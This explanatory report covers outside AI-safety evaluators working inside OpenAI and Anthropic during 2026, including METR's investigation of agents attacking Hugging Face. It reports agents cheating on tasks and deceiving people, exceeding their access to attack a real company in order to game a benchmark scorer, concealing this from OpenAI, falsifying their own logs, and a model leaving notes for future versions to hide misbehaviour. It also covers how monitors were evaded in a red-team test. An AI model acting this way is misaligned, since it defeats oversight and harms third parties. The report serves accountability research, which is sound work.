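Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, so the published list of four participants doesn't show whether another company started and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

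METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editorial practice, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss because a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the worst safeguards.

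### What METR found at the four companies

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected agents to become substantially better at this within months. Wiblin's summary leaves out "plausibly", which makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

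METR measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did best when they could easily check their progress. They could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Wiblin gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs.

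METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Wiblin thinks the main reason an agent might start a rogue deployment in 2026 is to get extra computing power to help it complete its task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

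The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality and an agent could disable or fool them. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read this reasoning would probably detect a plot.

Readers can check some of the evidence for these findings but not all of it:

| Finding | Public evidence | Evidence that readers cannot check |
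|---|---|---|
| Agents are strong at software and weak at strategy and stealth | Tests of public models; published accounts of real-world use | Tests of internal models; companies' accounts of how staff use agents |
| Agents often deceive or overreach on hard tasks | System cards and other published incident reports | Full details of incidents that companies reported privately to METR |
| Models need written reasoning for hard tasks | Some published research on misleading reasoning | Information about the models' architecture; how companies trained the models' reasoning |
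| Monitors catch many problems, but agents could get past them | METR's account of a test at Anthropic | Companies' descriptions of their own monitoring |

The most reassuring finding, that models need to reason in writing, depends heavily on private information from the companies. They gave METR details of their models' architecture that ruled out long chains of reasoning without a written chain of thought. They also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR supported the finding with its own tests of how well models did without written reasoning. But readers of the public report would be unlikely to notice if a company's statements were wrong or incomplete.

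The evidence about monitoring was uneven because METR had tested monitoring from inside only one company. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, they would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming, and a current model would have to do much of that thinking in its chain of thought.

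Rein also collected 16 attack strategies that worked and 16 that did not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile model within days, or weeks at most. Anthropic fixed one weakness he found within a day. METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI, published in October, and also found new vulnerabilities. In May, though, METR had only the other companies' own information about how well their monitoring worked.

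### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed test environments.

METR happened to be working on a plan for investigating this kind of incident and published it on 28 July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to find out what the agents had done and why, whether particular training runs had encouraged it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

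The next day, OpenAI agreed to a much narrower investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They had seven questions to answer. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment and collaboration. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

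These exclusions mattered because there had been earlier signs of trouble. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, so OpenAI started a security investigation and paused some evaluations. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The outside investigators described these events, but their job did not include judging whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests.

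### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, from 29 to 31 July, and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators thought this selection was too incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put the data together and to run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts.

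In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

The extra visits changed the results. The investigators had assumed, for example, that a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a large project, and only learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. To check how complete the final data were, they randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although small parts of many transcripts were missing.

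As usual, METR took no payment. Donors fund its work, and by mid-August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But OpenAI let the investigators use its models for free to analyse the data, which they estimated was worth $400,000, and raised its usual usage limits so they could process the data quickly. Few university groups could pay for that much computing, so in a similar investigation they would probably need the same help from the company they were investigating.

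### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and used it as a message board. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release as a product. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had switched off its cyber misuse filters for the test. METR had completed its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only weeks earlier, but that evaluation could not have covered the research model, which accounted for most of the attackers.

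The benchmark contributed to the behaviour. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and worked together to trick the program that scored them. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how this scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack.

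Agents often recognised that attacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, and most continued anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and that none did. One agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its unauthorised access.

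Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found small false entries that the agents had apparently made as experiments. They found no case in which an agent had managed to erase evidence, but could not rule this out. Such tampering is a serious problem for any outside reviewer, because the transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

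### Using AI to investigate AI

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens. The three investigators could read only a small part of them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to check. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow.

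The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

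The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not rule out that it had lied to them, though they noticed no specific case. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that doing the investigation in six days without AI would have been impossible. More time, or a second model from a different developer to check the first, would have made the results more reliable.

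The main numbers are probably sound, since the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and compare their data with OpenAI's. The investigators' interpretation of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on passages that the AI analysts selected and summarised.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the internal model had been trained and used. The investigators stated that nothing else it removed was important to their conclusions.

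OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation led to no changes in tone. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they had known a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their editing decisions.

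OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which drew partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see this account before publication and did not check its claims, so readers have only OpenAI's own statements about whether its remedies will work.

The investigation did give people outside OpenAI an account that the company had not written. A month later, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a Senate subcommittee. He said policymakers needed reliable, factual information about how AI systems had behaved (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR was also investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

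### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second risk assessment, from August to October 2026, METR covered only Anthropic and asked how much AI was speeding up AI research there. If AI systems help build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than developers or governments expect.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR much more access for the new assessment. It shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and its estimates of their progress, and let METR interview its researchers.

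METR published its results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its earlier rate. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it.

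People still directed the research, and much of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Earlier in the year, 349 technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to posts collected on Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The two surveys asked about different models and used different measures, but the gap between their results is a good reason to give more weight to the benchmark scores.

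Three of the models in the assessment had finished training between July and October, and Anthropic had released none of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that with public models alone, a sceptic could have attributed the change to a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. An evaluator who had seen only released models would have had weaker evidence that progress was speeding up.

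### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material was important. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it had been free to share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss.

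METR reported that it had seen no significant obstacles that might slow further progress, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and readers cannot judge for themselves.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said METR had been completely independent in forming them.

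McCandlish's argument is reasonable for specific research methods. It is harder to assess for the evidence as a whole, because Anthropic decided what was too dangerous to publish and also has a commercial interest in secrecy. An independent referee with access to the full report could have checked whether each redaction was justified, much as a regulator does when a social media company objects to a researcher's request for data.

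METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position on its safety policy's thresholds.

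For a smaller review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. In the larger assessment, METR saw far more, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. An evaluator with deeper access learns more secrets, so it may publish a smaller share of what it knows. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

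### METR's proposal for regular assessments

In September, Cotra argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. Developers do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She wanted the evidence to be public so that experts could develop standards without relying on somebody's private judgement, but METR's November report disclosed much less than she had called for.

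METR published its own proposal on 14 October. METR lists three subjects on which the public needs more evidence, and wrote a companion paper about each:

- **Alignment:** what has gone wrong inside the company, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse problems
- **Control:** whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- **Research:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities

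Some of this requires access close to an employee's, because a reviewer has to know about internal incidents and how the company trained the models involved, which test scores don't show. METR also asked developers to let it interview staff in private, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Employees may know about problems that no document records, and they might otherwise hesitate to disagree with their managers.

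METR proposed to publish its assessments promptly and to state what it was not allowed to see and where the company made redactions. This would address two weaknesses of the spring exercise, in which companies could withdraw silently and METR did not report every redaction, but readers would still not see evidence that was withheld or redacted.

Anthropic responded the next day by announcing that six METR employees had roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

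Anthropic's offer excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. The last exclusion could handicap METR, which relied on information about architecture in the spring to conclude that models needed to reason in writing. If a future model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would be less useful. METR might then have to depend on Anthropic to tell it that the design had changed.

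## Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, September to December 2026

Anthropic's offer to METR partly fulfilled a promise that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a month earlier. Sam Altman had promised much the same for OpenAI on the same day as Amodei. Both companies then spent weeks negotiating terms, and the evaluators at OpenAI got considerably less than Altman had promised.

### The pledges of 12 September

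Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Most of Amodei's plan needed the agreement of competitors or governments, but he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic whatever the others did.

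The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei called them "permanent". According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and they could talk directly to employees. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside the bank's staff.

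He also promised that they could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes the promised access as similar to an employee's. OpenAI addressed publication a few days later, saying that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

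OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessments that month. It wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information.

Assessors and companies normally agree on the scope before a test of a single model, which prevents misunderstandings. But an assessor who notices something odd that leads outside that scope has to ask the company before following it, whereas a bank supervisor can usually follow it from one department into the next. OpenAI and Apollo had a dispute over scope in December.

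### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak to employees.

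Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out many details. There was no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic therefore chose to pay Accenture directly, though it thought the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers.

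On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". In their view, leading AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should also refuse any payment that depends on its findings. Reuters, apparently describing the same letter, later counted more than 200 signatures and reported that the signatories also asked for broad access and protection from retaliation.

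Faculty belongs to Accenture, not to an AI developer, but the condition about other business may be a problem. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. If many of these clients use Anthropic's models, Accenture has a reason to avoid findings that would discourage them from doing so. Anthropic saw Accenture's work with clients as an advantage, because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice.

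Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funding. METR refuses to take developers' money, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small and many of its specialists have worked for or alongside a developer, so it would be hard to find an evaluator that nobody could object to. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

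### The October negotiations

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival.

The two sides discussed some measures against leaks, including having the company's employees observe the embedded team as it worked. This would make theft harder, but the company would also learn which records the evaluators had opened and what they suspected. Staff might also speak less freely to the evaluators with a colleague in the room.

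Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large consulting firm could set up separate teams, but a small non-profit may have only a few people who can do the work. The rule evidently didn't apply to whole organisations, since METR had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-November.

A more basic problem, according to a person with knowledge of evaluators' past dealings with the developers, is that the information a company most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. One example is details of a model's architecture, which METR had relied on in the spring.

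By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the report of significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. But for new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they got to know each other.

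A right to approve a report is editorial control, which Amodei had said embedded evaluators should be free from. Anthropic has reason to worry that an inexperienced evaluator might misread a result or reveal a secret by accident, but it needs only a right to comment to correct errors. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could be both paying for its reports and approving them. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" for people to trust what evaluators report.

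OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. How much evaluators can publish depends on the definition of "confidential". The terms OpenAI published in 2025 included every output of an unreleased model and any analysis of it. Under that definition, OpenAI could redact most of a report on such a model.

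Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought evaluators would feel pressure whatever the terms of the contract. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and she told Reuters that evaluators "know that it comes at a cost".

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, within weeks of Altman's pledge. All three had been closely involved in METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

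OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were dismissed. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation concerned confidential information shared with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this but did not describe the rest publicly. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

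The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for advocating safety measures and that the official reasons were a pretext. All three had recently voiced alarm in public. Balesni, for instance, had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, they asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and not to use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

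The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, and the researchers may not know everything its investigation found. But embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain records and point out what is missing from them. The uncertainty makes this harder, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to share have good reason to say as little as possible.

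Balesni later said that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. Altman had already promised them employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all. He said "nobody had a good answer".

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, discussed below. California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80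 incidents showing a "loss of control".

Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had recently reported an example from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions for its own future versions to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from users. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
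- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- People or monitoring systems could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within that run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

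The table compares the four arrangements. It draws on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for Transluce's terms, on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on press reports of Apollo's terms. A dash means that these sources do not cover the point.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
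| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks, from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers; number not given |
| Models and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Models' internal activity |
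| Access to employees | People whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | — | Researchers who can provide context | — |
| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
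| May not publish | What employees said, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | — | Results about internal-only models | — |
| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; direct appeal to the committee possible | — |

Unlike the others, Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire might well help OpenAI train safer models, but the public shouldn't expect an independent judgement from it.

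OpenAI and METR had also agreed in principle on a second assessment, but had not yet settled its scope. It would examine OpenAI's monitoring and be broader than the three-week exercise that METR and Redwood published in October.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

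Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks during training. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report it, subject to OpenAI's redactions. If the records don't settle the question, or Apollo doesn't have them, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI attests that the system was off, Apollo can publish this, citing the attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

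A rule like this makes sense because employees misremember things, and an engineer on one team may not know that another team had a backup system running. A formal statement is also more useful to the public than a remark in a meeting because it would be harder for OpenAI to disown.

The rule works worst for facts that no document records, which are the main reason to interview employees. OpenAI can keep such a fact out of the report by declining to attest to it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined, but they might not learn how serious the matter was, because Apollo could hardly describe it without publishing what the employee said.

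A request for an attestation might also reveal which employee had spoken to Apollo. Apollo is allowed to discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees, and Infobae reports that formal conversations must go on record. If only three people know about a fault and Apollo has interviewed one of them, OpenAI could easily guess the source. After the October dismissals, some employees may prefer to tell Apollo only what is already in the documents.

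### Transluce's two audiences

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models, so its public report will draw only on its work on released models. Its full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee.

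The public report could therefore be accurate but misleading. Suppose OpenAI's tests detect 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model, but only half in a more capable internal one. If the public report gives only the first figure and the second goes only to the committee, readers might conclude that the tests work well when they are already failing on the internal model.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model, and METR and Redwood could tell the public how that model behaved. Under Transluce's terms, they could have published only what they learned about GPT-5.6 Sol.

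The committee's role partly makes up for this. Brundage and colleagues accept shortened public reports if a company's board gets the full text, and Transluce's agreement meets that condition. OpenAI's management can't keep a bad result from the committee, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions directly to it. But Transluce doesn't mention any requirement that the committee reply, act or publish anything. It also doesn't explain what happens to results about an internal model that OpenAI later releases.

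Transluce has more freedom to describe its working conditions, which it will document using the AEF-1 standard. It can request more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI may still redact some of the evidence for Transluce's claims, but Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

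### How close this is to an employee's access

Three days before OpenAI's announcement, Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. The published terms support this. Amodei's evaluators were to be permanent, while Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. An employee on a risk team can ask a colleague in another department about something strange, but Apollo has to stay within agreed claims, models and periods, and can discuss confidential matters only with people OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, though it agreed not to hide data merely because they could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

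thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Messages between employees can show when they first noticed a problem and whether anyone overruled them, which a final report on an incident may leave out. OpenAI has a reasonable objection to opening all of them, since they also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. It could perhaps let evaluators search the channels about a particular incident or training run.

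thezvi's more serious criticism concerns the purpose of the assessments. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company followed its own safety practices and commitments. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers this. They deal with models, tests and monitoring. An evaluator could complete any of them without learning whether OpenAI had, for instance, ignored a warning from its staff before restarting a test.

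Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to.

OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said that no standard for embedded assessments existed when it developed the procedures with the evaluators' input. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then get access to more models and learn how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions.

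Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, and considered it essential that OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. It still wants employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. John Steidley of Palisade Research had earlier said that without seeing the training data, no one could tell whether a model did well on a shutdown-resistance test because its developer had trained it to pass such tests.

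The critics welcomed some of this. Calvin considered the four projects reasonable collaborations if they led to better ones, and thezvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. The evaluators will see training records that outsiders have rarely been able to study, so their work could produce valuable findings. But the pilots are separate investigations with agreed subjects. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, which thezvi took as a sign that the company was moving away from it.

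Anthropic came closer to the promise with the access and editorial freedom it offered METR in October. thezvi nevertheless judges that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is giving evaluators the full access it promised. thezvi's explanation, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect, which makes real employee-level access expensive and awkward.

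Amodei still supports the idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation, including employee-like access for embedded evaluators.

### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's retelling of a TechCrunch report, he said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's entire scope as part of training a single model. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' intentions.

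Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while talks were continuing. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

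Both statements may be largely true. Chen confirmed that the training in question was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Such a run could produce an enormous number of transcripts and still be only part of one model's training. Neither man identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

A restriction like this would affect Apollo's four claims differently. Reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start examining the claim about training incentives, because a model might learn there that deception earns rewards. The claim about internal use is harder to assess because the models that staff have been using may come from earlier training runs, and Apollo would need records of how those models behaved.

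Even the claim about incentives covers more than one run. Amodei had attributed some of Anthropic's own incidents partly to faulty training environments that its filters had missed. An environment is a set of tasks together with a program that gives the rewards. Suppose Apollo can examine a randomly chosen 20% of the environments OpenAI uses, and would recognise any faulty one it saw. If there are k faulty environments, the probability that it sees at least one is approximately:

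1 − 0.8^k

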